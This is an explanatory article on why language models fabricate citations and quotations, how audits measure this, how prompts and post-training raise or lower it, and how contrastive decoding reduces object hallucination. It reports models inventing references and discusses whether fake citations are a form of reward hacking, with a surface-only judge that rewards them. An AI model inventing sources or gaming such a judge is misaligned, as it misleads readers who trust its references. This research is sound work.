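# Reducing fabricated citations and quotations in text-only language models

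## What fabricated citations and quotations are, and how common they are

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to draft reports, court filings and scientific papers, all of which need sources. When someone asks for a source, the model writes one the same way it writes everything else, and the result is sometimes wrong, which can happen in four ways.

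A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. A 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched the main bibliographic databases and found no such article. The term also covers citations that mix real and invented details. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attached the invented attribution "Kwiatkowska et al., 2011" to the identifier of a real bioinformatics paper on another subject.

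A *corrupted reference* identifies a real work but gets a detail wrong. The reference list of a 2021 paper included "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which Xu and colleagues traced to an article with a much longer title by the same two authors at the same conference. This error predates ChatGPT, and people made many such mistakes without AI.

A *fabricated quotation* attributes words to a source that does not contain them. In a June 2026 Techdirt post tagged *hallucinations*, Josh Richman listed five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

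An *unsupported citation* cites a real work for a claim that the work does not make, such as citing a trial that enrolled only adults as the source for a dose in children. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, notes that a database lookup exposes an invented reference but not this kind of error, because the work exists.

### How a model writes a reference

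Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, on the basis of all the text so far. A function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose a model has written an author and a title and has reached the last two digits of the year. The logits are 2.0 for "19", 1.5 for "20" and 0.5 for "18", and all other tokens have negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives these three tokens probabilities of about 55%, 33% and 12%. Decoding is the procedure that picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "19" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it writes "20"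 in about a third of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps and raises the probability of "19" to about 71%. The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation repeats for the next one.

The model does not check a catalogue at any point in this loop. If the training text contained a reference hundreds of times, the right token will usually have a high probability at every step, and the reference comes out right. If the training text hardly contained it, the softmax still produces probabilities that add up to one, and the most probable tokens may form a surname common in the field, a title made of the field's vocabulary and a prestigious venue. Xu and colleagues explain fabrication this way, and the results of their repeated runs fit. Real references recurred across runs much more often than invented ones, and those that recurred most were famous papers, such as the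 one that introduced U-Net, a widely used network for segmenting images.

Greedy decoding does not eliminate fabricated citations. It removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the most probable next token can still continue a reference to a work that doesn't exist. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) set the temperature to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding, and could still confirm fewer than half of the references that each model produced under each prompt.

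### From memory, or with the source in the prompt

All of that applies to the closed-book setting, in which the model answers from its training alone, without search or documents. When the source is in the prompt, the model can copy the exact words of a quotation instead of recalling them.

Larger models now copy quotations well. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of four clinical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to follow each clinical claim with a verbatim quote. A program then searched the cited section for each quote, ignoring formatting differences and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. It found every quote from Claude Opus 5 and 69.0% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

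Exact quotes did not ensure well-supported answers. The quotes supported every point in only 37.1% of Opus 5's claims, and most of the other claims were partly supported. When the researchers searched the same sections of the guidelines for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%, so the guidelines did support most of the claims, but the model had quoted too little of them.

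In a third setting, web search, models still produce many corrupted references. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the titles and first one or two authors of 931 papers and asked for their BibTeX entries (a standard machine-readable format for references). The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for the newest papers than for the most cited ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search.

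### How researchers count fabrications

To find out whether a reference is real, researchers look it up. The usual places are Crossref, the main registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to articles, and large catalogues such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. The lookup returns candidates, and a rule then has to settle whether any of them is the cited work. Zhao, Tang and Qian score each candidate like this:

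$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

The letters stand for agreement on title, authors, year and venue, each between 0 and 1. A reference is "existing" if it scores 0.85 or more, "fabricated" if it scores under 0.60, and "unresolved" if it scores anything in between. A reference whose only error is a year off by one scores 0.925 and counts as existing, so this kind of corruption does not show up in the results. A real title with entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 and is unresolved.

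The program left between 36% and 61% of references unresolved in nearly every combination of model and prompt. The three researchers checked a sample of 100 references by hand, including 35 that the program had left unresolved. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved, so an unresolved reference can't be assumed to be real.

Other teams classify these errors differently. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors counts as valid. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) also compares the first author, year and journal, and labels any disagreement a "metadata mismatch". Even these checks miss the most common corruption that Topaz, Zhang and colleagues found in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), where they compared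 every listed author. Among references that led to a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically, the model got the first author right and made up the rest.

A real reference can fail a database lookup. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, lists gaps in the index, badly parsed titles and odd formatting as innocent causes of failed matches, and treats its 239 unmatched references only as candidates for a manual search. In the *GhostCite* audit of published papers, software flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking them and found that 1,301 were real works, 490 were websites, code repositories and similar sources, and only 739 were invalid.

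A fabricated citation can also pass a lookup. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes a nonexistent paper that had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations. Automatic citation checkers that rely on such an index repeat the error.

Fabrication rates also depend on what they are a percentage of, so rates with different bases are not interchangeable. Tay reports the results of a *Lancet* audit that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers, out of about 2.5 million papers and 97.1 million checkable references. That is 0.11% of papers, or 0.004% of references. In laboratory tests, every reference comes from a model, whereas a published list mixes references from people and models, and an author may have removed the worst ones. Rates also depend on whether refusals are counted. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication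 rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. Among the responses in which it did give one, the rate was 21.3%.

### Fabricated references in published papers

In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, used a language model to discard non-academic items and repair badly parsed titles, and then searched Google Scholar for the titles that were still unmatched. The share of unmatched references had been roughly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they took that share as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess as fabricated.

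| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law working papers) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They reached their headline figure of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 by extrapolating the data from August to the end of the year, assuming that the trends held. For PubMed Central, they used a 10% sample of papers.

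The design avoids the false alarms common in reference-by-reference checking, but it doesn't establish that any particular reference is fabricated. It also assumes that nothing else raised the share of unmatched references after 2022. That seems fair, since the excess was larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine writing (a correlation of 0.44). If anything, the estimate is probably low, because the matching was lenient about spelling and could count a nonexistent work as real if several papers had already cited it.

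The errors are spread across many papers, with few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. Journal review removes few of these errors. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

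Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from eight machine learning and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. The rise suggests that language models contributed, but the overall share is weaker evidence because it includes corrupted references and some papers from before chatbots.

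### Fabricated references straight from the model

The same team also tested models directly and found a much higher rate of invalid references than in the published record. They asked thirteen models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science. Half of the 331,809 references extracted from the answers were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92% for GPT-5. It also rose with the supposed year of publication, from 27.61% for works dated 2000 to 98.75% for works dated 2025.

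The team pooled results from tests with web search on and off, so these are not purely closed-book rates. The prompt also distorted some of them. Every reference that xAI's Grok 4 gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because it had recombined the example papers in the prompt. The test also asked for thirty references at a time, which is more than most people request from an assistant.

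Zhao, Tang and Qian ran a strictly closed-book test that was closer to ordinary writing. They gave four models 144 research questions, 24 from software engineering and computer science and the rest from medicine, the humanities and other fields, and asked for a paragraph with five or eight references. This produced 17,443 references. With the plain prompt, the pipeline confirmed 38.1% of those from Claude Sonnet, 23.5% from GPT-4o, 9.0% from Qwen 2.5-14B and 6.8% from Llama 3.1-8B. The highest rate under any prompt was 47.5%, from Claude Sonnet when asked for a survey of related work.

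When the prompt instead restricted references to recent years, Claude Sonnet fell to 11.9% and GPT-4o to 1.9%. Both models nearly always kept to the permitted years, but they gave references that the pipeline could not confirm. A check of format and dates alone would have passed these references. All four models are old, so the ordering of the conditions is probably more informative than the percentages themselves.

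Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released up to May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models for the missing reference and its identifier, without web search. The models fabricated references in 55.4% of their responses overall, and the five released in 2026 did so in 35.3%. The test was hard because in 50 of the passages the removed reference was itself a fabrication from the published literature, so a fitting paper may not have existed. The prompt also insisted on a reference, and Naboulsi (2026) found in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that such requests by themselves increase fabrication in models trained as assistants.

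In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in GPT-3.5's short literature reviews, and 18% of those in GPT-4's, were fabricated. For *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models. They report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate a citation, though some other models still do. They class the 2023 finding as expired, their label for an effect that has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less.

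The lowest fabrication rates come from *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions on Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 statute sections from memory, all of them real. Gemini 4 Argon made up one section in 3,692 citations, and Claude Fable 5.2 made up one in 4,940. GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of its citations. Weaker models did far worse. Across all 33 models, most of the invented citations named laws that do not exist.

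These last results do not prove that the best models have stopped fabricating citations. The Thai test counts only statute sections that do not exist, but the sections are numbered in a closed list, so a wrong number will often still belong to a real one. In a literature review, the model chooses what to cite and can keep to works mentioned often in its training text. It has no such choice when it must fill a gap in a biomedical passage or is asked for papers from the last few years. Earlier models failed most under those conditions, which the Thai and literature-review tests leave largely unexamined.

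## How requests for sources and post-training affect fabrication

Whether a model leaves out a reference it hasn't learned depends on the prompt and on post-training. Post-training uses examples, preferences or rewards to turn a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant. Naboulsi tested the effects of both the prompt and post-training in a pre-registered study, publicly recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before any model answered a question.

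### Nine hundred questions and four prompts

The questions cover US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical papers. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 about obscure but real works, and 100 about invented works. The obscure papers had 2 to 49 citations, while the well-known scientific papers had at least 1,000. Naboulsi searched the main databases for each invented work and rejected any that resembled a real one.

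Twelve publicly available checkpoints, or saved versions of models, answered the questions. They come from three families, which are Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion (both built on Meta's Llama 3.1) and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family has a base model and three later versions. The first comes after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. The second comes after preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The third is the finished assistant, which for Tülu 3 has also gone through reinforcement learning.

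Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers:

- The neutral prompt was the question alone.
- The citation prompt added a request for at least two academic citations.
- The abstention prompt told the model to say so plainly if it was not certain that a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.
- The length prompt asked for at least three substantial paragraphs and did not mention sources.

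The length prompt controls for answer length. A request for citations might increase fabrication merely by making answers longer, since longer answers have more room for citations.

An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and an answer without citations counted as clean. Software first looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed those that the databases had not confirmed. In a hand check, 8 of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed turned out to be fabricated, so Naboulsi had the language model review 6,852 of the confirmed citations as well. The figures below include that correction unless described as uncorrected.

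The absolute rates are still rough. In a blind check of 150 citations, the procedure flagged 78% of those Naboulsi had labelled as fabricated, and 22% of its fabrication flags were wrong. Only Naboulsi labelled citations by hand. Differences between prompts are more dependable than the rates because the same procedure was used for every prompt.

### The effect of asking for citations

Post-trained checkpoints fabricated a citation in 34% of their answers with the neutral prompt and 74% with the citation prompt. The uncorrected rates were 32% and 57%. Longer answers explain part of the increase, since the length prompt produced a rate of 45%, but the rate with the citation prompt was still 28 percentage points higher than with the length prompt (13 points uncorrected).

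The fabrication rate of the three base models instead fell from 9% to less than 1%. This drop doesn't show that they cited more accurately, because they rarely cited anything and mostly stopped when the prompt asked for citations. Across all four prompts, 5.3% of the answers from OLMo 2's base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% of those from the finished assistant.

Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but ran only twelve, which left one of the main tests with too little statistical power. Naboulsi therefore added the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B and both the base and assistant versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The result for post-trained models (35% to 75%) barely changed, but the Qwen base model behaved like an assistant. It fabricated in 47.8% of its answers to the neutral prompt and 71.7% of those to the citation prompt, while the Llama 70B base model fell from 23.0%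 to 0.2%. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The finding about base models therefore holds for three particular models and can't be stated as a general rule.

Part of the effect comes from the number of citations, since an answer with three citations has more chances to contain a false one than an answer with one. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the citation prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held fixed, the factor was 2.28 times as large. However, the prompt caused the extra citations, so the smaller figure is not a better estimate of the prompt's effect.

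The result may not carry over to commercial assistants. In an earlier pilot with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, the length prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.25 and the citation prompt by 2.79, whereas in the main study the citation prompt had the larger effect. The main study included no closed models, and its open models are small or old by current standards.

### Where in post-training the rise happens

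The table gives the share of answers with a fabricated citation at each stage, across all four prompts.

| Family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

Most of the increase in fabrication occurs during supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation adds between 12 and 16 points, and the last stage adds almost nothing. The larger Tülu model fabricates less than the smaller one at every stage of post-training, though the gap is modest for a model almost nine times the size.

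Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure works. If missing knowledge were the whole cause, a model should treat obscure papers, which it is unlikely to remember, the same as nonexistent ones, which it cannot remember. If training had instead taught models to make their answers look well sourced, they should be most inclined to fabricate when a real reference exists but they can't produce it.

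Fabrication rose about as steeply on well-known works as on obscure ones, contrary to the prediction that it would rise more steeply on obscure works. On obscure works, it rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished assistants. For each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 1.09 times as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), so the data were compatible with no difference. In a larger set of fifteen checkpoints, the ratio was 0.93, meaning the odds grew faster for well-known works. The larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, up from 73%, so its null result is some evidence against the prediction.

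### A judge that saw only the surface

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a program whose scores determine which kinds of answer the assistant learns to give. Naboulsi built a simple one to test whether a careless reward model would favour the checkpoints that fabricate more. It used four features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and the venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed.

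Naboulsi trained this judge on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the finished assistant. It rated the assistant's answer higher in 85.8% of pairs, almost entirely because the assistant gave more citations, averaging 1.31 per answer compared with the base model's 0.09. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, it rated the assistant's answer higher in 51.6%, close to chance.

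Only 48 of those 904 equal pairs produced a preference, and the rest were ties. That is too few to tell us much about whether plausible names and venues would also sway a judge. The experiment does show that counting sources without checking them favours the models that fabricate more. It is weaker evidence about actual training, since no developer is known to have used this judge.

### Three explanations

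Missing knowledge is the simplest explanation for fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalise this explanation for base models, using facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The intuition comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If many items appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to answers match how often those answers are correct.

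The authors, year and venue of a little-cited paper are largely facts of this kind. Naboulsi's neutral prompt produced the pattern one would expect, with more fabrication the harder the work was to know. These figures cover all twelve checkpoints, including the base models:

| Questions about | Neutral prompt | Citation prompt | Abstention prompt | Length prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known works | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
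| Obscure but real works | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| Nonexistent works | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. All ten did worse when the prompt asked for recent papers than when it asked for foundational ones. In structural engineering, 50.1% of references failed verification, compared with 26.6% in AI and language processing, a field with far more text online.

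But missing knowledge can't fully explain fabrication. In the first row of the table, fabrication on well-known works nearly triples when the prompt asks for citations, even though the models' knowledge hasn't changed. The prompt's request for at least two citations may partly explain the increase, since a model that knew the famous paper still had to find a second reference. Even so, it could have stopped at one. Lack of knowledge explains why a reference comes out wrong once the model starts writing it, but not why the model starts writing it.

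The second explanation is that training rewards answers for looking sourced. Kalai and colleagues make the related argument that most tests of language models encourage guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. A model that is 10% sure of an answer, for example, expects 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests are therefore also tuning them to guess.

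Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose the instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points:

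| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 9-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −8.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

The incentive to guess can be stronger for citations than in an exam. An exam marks a wrong guess as wrong, but a judge that counts references without looking them up, such as Naboulsi's surface judge, gives an invented one full marks. The model is then rewarded for inventing a reference even when it has no chance of being right.

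The experimental results only partly support this explanation. Fabrication does rise with post-training, and a crude reward would encourage it. But most of the rise comes with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples and no reward model scores its answers. The habit could have come from those examples, in which case reward is at best an indirect cause. The failed prediction about obscure works also counts against the explanation. Naboulsi judges it "possibly, but not proven" that fake citations are a form of reward hacking (scoring well on a stand-in for quality while doing worse on quality itself), because the study never changed the reward. Goyal did change it in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, by rewarding references that check out, but an improvement from a better reward would not prove that the usual one caused the problem.

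The third explanation is instruction-following. Post-training teaches a model to do what the prompt asks, and if the prompt asks for two citations and the model knows none, it can only comply by making them up. This fits the jump at supervised fine-tuning, where models first learn to follow instructions. It also fits the base models, which mostly ignored the request, and the odd Qwen model, which cited heavily despite its label. The length prompt doesn't rule this explanation out, because that control only separates the effect of asking for citations from the effect of length.

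Instruction-following combined with missing knowledge explains most of what Naboulsi found and needs fewer assumptions than reward hacking. It explains less well why the models so rarely answer a request by saying that they know of no source, which would also be a reasonable reply to a person. Kalai and colleagues' argument helps explain this, because models were unlikely to learn such replies if development never rewarded them. The three causes can all operate at once, and the existing experiments don't show how much each contributes.

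### Changing the prompt

If requests for sources cause much of the fabrication, the easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Naboulsi's abstention prompt reduced the fabrication rate by almost three quarters for both nonexistent and obscure works, but only from 16.2% to 11.4% for well-known ones. The effect varied a lot between checkpoints, so the average is a poor guide to how the prompt will affect a particular model.

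The abstention prompt reduced fabrication mainly by making models cite less. The share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% under the neutral prompt to 31.9%. Answers that did include citations were also less likely to contain a fabricated one. Combining Naboulsi's rates gives a share of about a third, compared with about half under the neutral prompt, even though these answers had slightly more citations each.

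A third is still a lot for models that had just been told a wrong citation was worse than none. Kalai and colleagues found the same failure on a small scale when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such instructions can work only if the model has some usable signal of whether its answer is likely to be right, and acts on that signal.

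Other instructions in the prompt also affect fabrication. Naser instructed models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. In response to requests for foundational papers, 55.0% of the references failed verification, compared with 74.1% for recent papers. These rates can include real papers cited with incorrect details, but they leave little doubt that asking for confidence was not enough to prevent fabrication. Requiring a minimum number of references conflicts with permission to abstain, since a model that is confident of only three papers has to break one of the two instructions.

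Zhao, Tang and Qian saw a similar effect when they combined several demands in one prompt: eight references, recent years only, the structure of a literature survey, and no claims of access to training documents. The share of references they could confirm fell to 10.6% for Claude Sonnet and 0.5% for GPT-4o, though the models still supplied 7.4 to 8 references per answer. Asking for more references is not always harmful. Claude Sonnet did better with the survey prompt alone, as the previous section noted, but Qwen 2.5-14B did worse, dropping from 9.0% to 2.0%. A plausible reason is that Claude Sonnet, the stronger model, had more real papers to draw on.

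Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared strict and loose citation requirements in 36 academic-style documents generated with newer systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot). Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while documents written without them more often contained unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the pattern agrees with the larger studies and adds a point they miss, which is that loosening the requirement may replace bad references with unsupported claims.

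Naser instructed ten models not to cite specific papers, authors or references, and repeated the ban in the question, according to the appendix. The 3,030 answers contained no formal citations. Naser described these answers as "unprompted" and concluded that requests to cite cause citation fabrication, with no underlying tendency in the models. But the result shows only that the models obeyed an instruction not to cite. It doesn't show what they do when the prompt leaves the choice to them. Naboulsi's neutral prompt comes closer to that situation, and two thirds of the answers contained a citation. Even this isn't a pure test, because many of the questions were about a particular work.

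Banning citations therefore removes the fabricated ones, but it also removes all the real ones. For most uses, letting the model abstain and setting no minimum number of references looks like a better choice. None of these studies tested asking for citations with the explicit penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose.

### What is lost when a model cites less

Naboulsi's figures imply that roughly 34% of answers under the neutral prompt contained citations and no fabricated ones, compared with about 21% under the abstention prompt. The abstention instruction therefore removed two thirds of the answers with fabrications, but also about two fifths of the answers whose citations were all real. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. In a court filing, one invented case can do more harm than several missing ones, while someone starting a literature search may prefer a long list and check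 it.

Models can also decline too often. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of abstention on general questions, without citations. In that test, an instruction to abstain reduced made-up answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to zero, but it also caused needless abstention on 10% of the questions that had an answer. GPT-3.5 still made up answers 6% of the time.

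Differences between models show a similar tradeoff between a low failure rate and a high number of confirmed references. Naser gave all ten models the same prompts. GPT-5 mini had the lowest failure rate, 11.4%, but produced only 3,149 confirmed references, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had a failure rate of 28.9% and produced 6,023. A user who can check references easily might find DeepSeek's list more useful.

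The references confirmed as real are also not a representative sample of the literature. Those from GPT-5 mini had a median of 1,036 citations, while a typical paper in those fields has between 50 and 100. All ten models tended to cite heavily cited work, and the two most accurate models had the highest medians. If a model gives only references it can reproduce reliably, it will mostly cite famous papers, which the reader is most likely to know already, and tend to leave out obscure studies that bear directly on the question.

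Finally, a model can leave out a citation and still make the same false claim, which none of the fabrication rates in this section would count. The reader then has no reference to look up, whereas searching for an invented one would reveal that it doesn't exist.

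## Decoding adjustments from image description: visual contrastive decoding and ReWEIGH

Decoding adjustments change a model's logits directly, so they affect the choice of token whether or not the model would have followed a prompt to leave out information it lacks. Visual contrastive decoding and ReWEIGH do this for models that describe pictures, where anyone can check the description against the picture. Related methods for text use a document in place of the picture.

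### Objects that are likely in text but absent from the picture

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which take up positions in the model's input much as text tokens do. When the model describes the picture, each token it generates depends partly on the picture and partly on what usually comes next in text. If the second influence outweighs the first, the model may name an object that isn't in the picture, an error known as object hallucination.

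*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two causes of object hallucination. One is the language prior, which is what the model has learned from text alone. A model given a picture of a black banana may still write "yellow", because text usually describes bananas that way. The other is the co-occurrence of objects in the training pictures. In one example, a model describing a painting of a seated dog added a dining table and a fork, which often appear in pictures with chairs.

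The usual measure of these errors is CHAIR. A program searches each caption for the names of 80 kinds of object, using a fixed list of synonyms, and compares them with the objects that people have labelled in the picture. It produces two figures:

$$\text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

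Suppose one caption names four objects, all of them present in the picture, and another names six, one of them absent. CHAIR<sub>S</sub> is then 50% and CHAIR<sub>I</sub> is 10%. A model can lower both figures by naming fewer objects, so researchers also report recall, the share of objects in the pictures that the captions mention. The values depend on the prompt and the maximum caption length, so they are comparable only within a paper.

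A second test, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a chair. The right answer is "yes" half the time. The questions with the answer "no" name random absent objects in the easiest version. In the hardest version, called adversarial, they name absent objects that often appear with those in the picture.

### Visual contrastive decoding

Leng and colleagues' method runs the model twice for each token with the same preceding text, once with the clean picture and once with a copy in which random noise hides much of the detail. With the noisy copy, the model relies more on its language prior and on co-occurrence. In the banana example, "black" became less probable as the noise increased, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". The second pass therefore shows roughly what the model would write with little visual information.

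Let $z$ be a token's logit in the clean pass and $z^*$ its logit in the noised pass. The difference $z - z^*$ measures how much a clear view of the picture raises the token. The method multiplies this difference by a strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the clean logit:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z - z^*) = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\,z^*$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. Leng and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$.

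An idealised case shows why the formula might work. Suppose that each clean logit is the sum of a contribution $v$ from the picture and a contribution $t$ from the text, and that noise removes $v$ while leaving $t$ untouched. The adjusted logit is then

$$(1+\alpha)(v+t) - \alpha t = (1+\alpha)\,v + t$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the picture's contribution doubles and the text's stays the same. A real network may not separate the two so neatly, and the method depends on the noise removing the picture's contribution but not the text's.

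Here is the calculation for the banana, with invented logits and only two possible tokens:

| Token | Clean logit | Noised logit | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 60% | 17% |
| black | 2.6 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 40% | 83% |

The adjustment corrects the error because noise hurts "black" more than "yellow". Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state this as a general condition. For a true token $A$ and a false token $B$, the lead of $A$ over $B$ changes by

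$$\alpha\,\big[(z_A - z_A^*) - (z_B - z_B^*)\big]$$

In the example this is 1.6 − (−0.4), or 2.0, which turns a deficit of 0.4 for "black" into a lead of 1.6. If noise had instead lowered the logit for "yellow" to 1.0 and the logit for "black" only to 1.6, the adjusted logits would have been 5.0 and 3.6, and the probability of the wrong answer, "yellow", would have risen from 60% to 80%.

The subtraction can also promote nonsense. Add a third token, "purple", with a clean logit of −1.0 and a noised logit of −8.0. Its adjusted logit is 6.0, higher than that of "black", although the model considered it very unlikely in both passes. Leng and colleagues guard against this with a *plausibility constraint* taken from earlier work on text. A token $w$ stays in the running only if its probability in the clean pass satisfies

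$$p(w) \ge \beta \max_{u} p(u)$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.1, so a token must be at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. This means its logit must be within about 2.3 of the highest. The logit of "purple" is 4.0 below that of "yellow", so the constraint removes "purple".

The method needs no training, and it improved accuracy in its first tests. LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, answered 83.3% of the easiest POPE questions correctly without the method and 87.7% with it, on photographs from MS COCO, a large collection with labelled objects. Across three models and all versions of the test, the largest gain was 5.8 percentage points.

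The comparison was with sampling, not greedy decoding, and LLaVA-1.5 improved by saying "yes" more often, both of which turned out to matter. The model's recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, while the share of its "yes" answers that were right fell slightly, from 92.1% to 91.4%.

### What greedy decoding and a bias towards "yes" explain

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) repeated the POPE test on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, using greedy decoding in both conditions. GQA is another collection of images.

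| POPE questions | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, contrastive | Answers "yes", greedy | Answers "yes", contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random absent objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial absent objects | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

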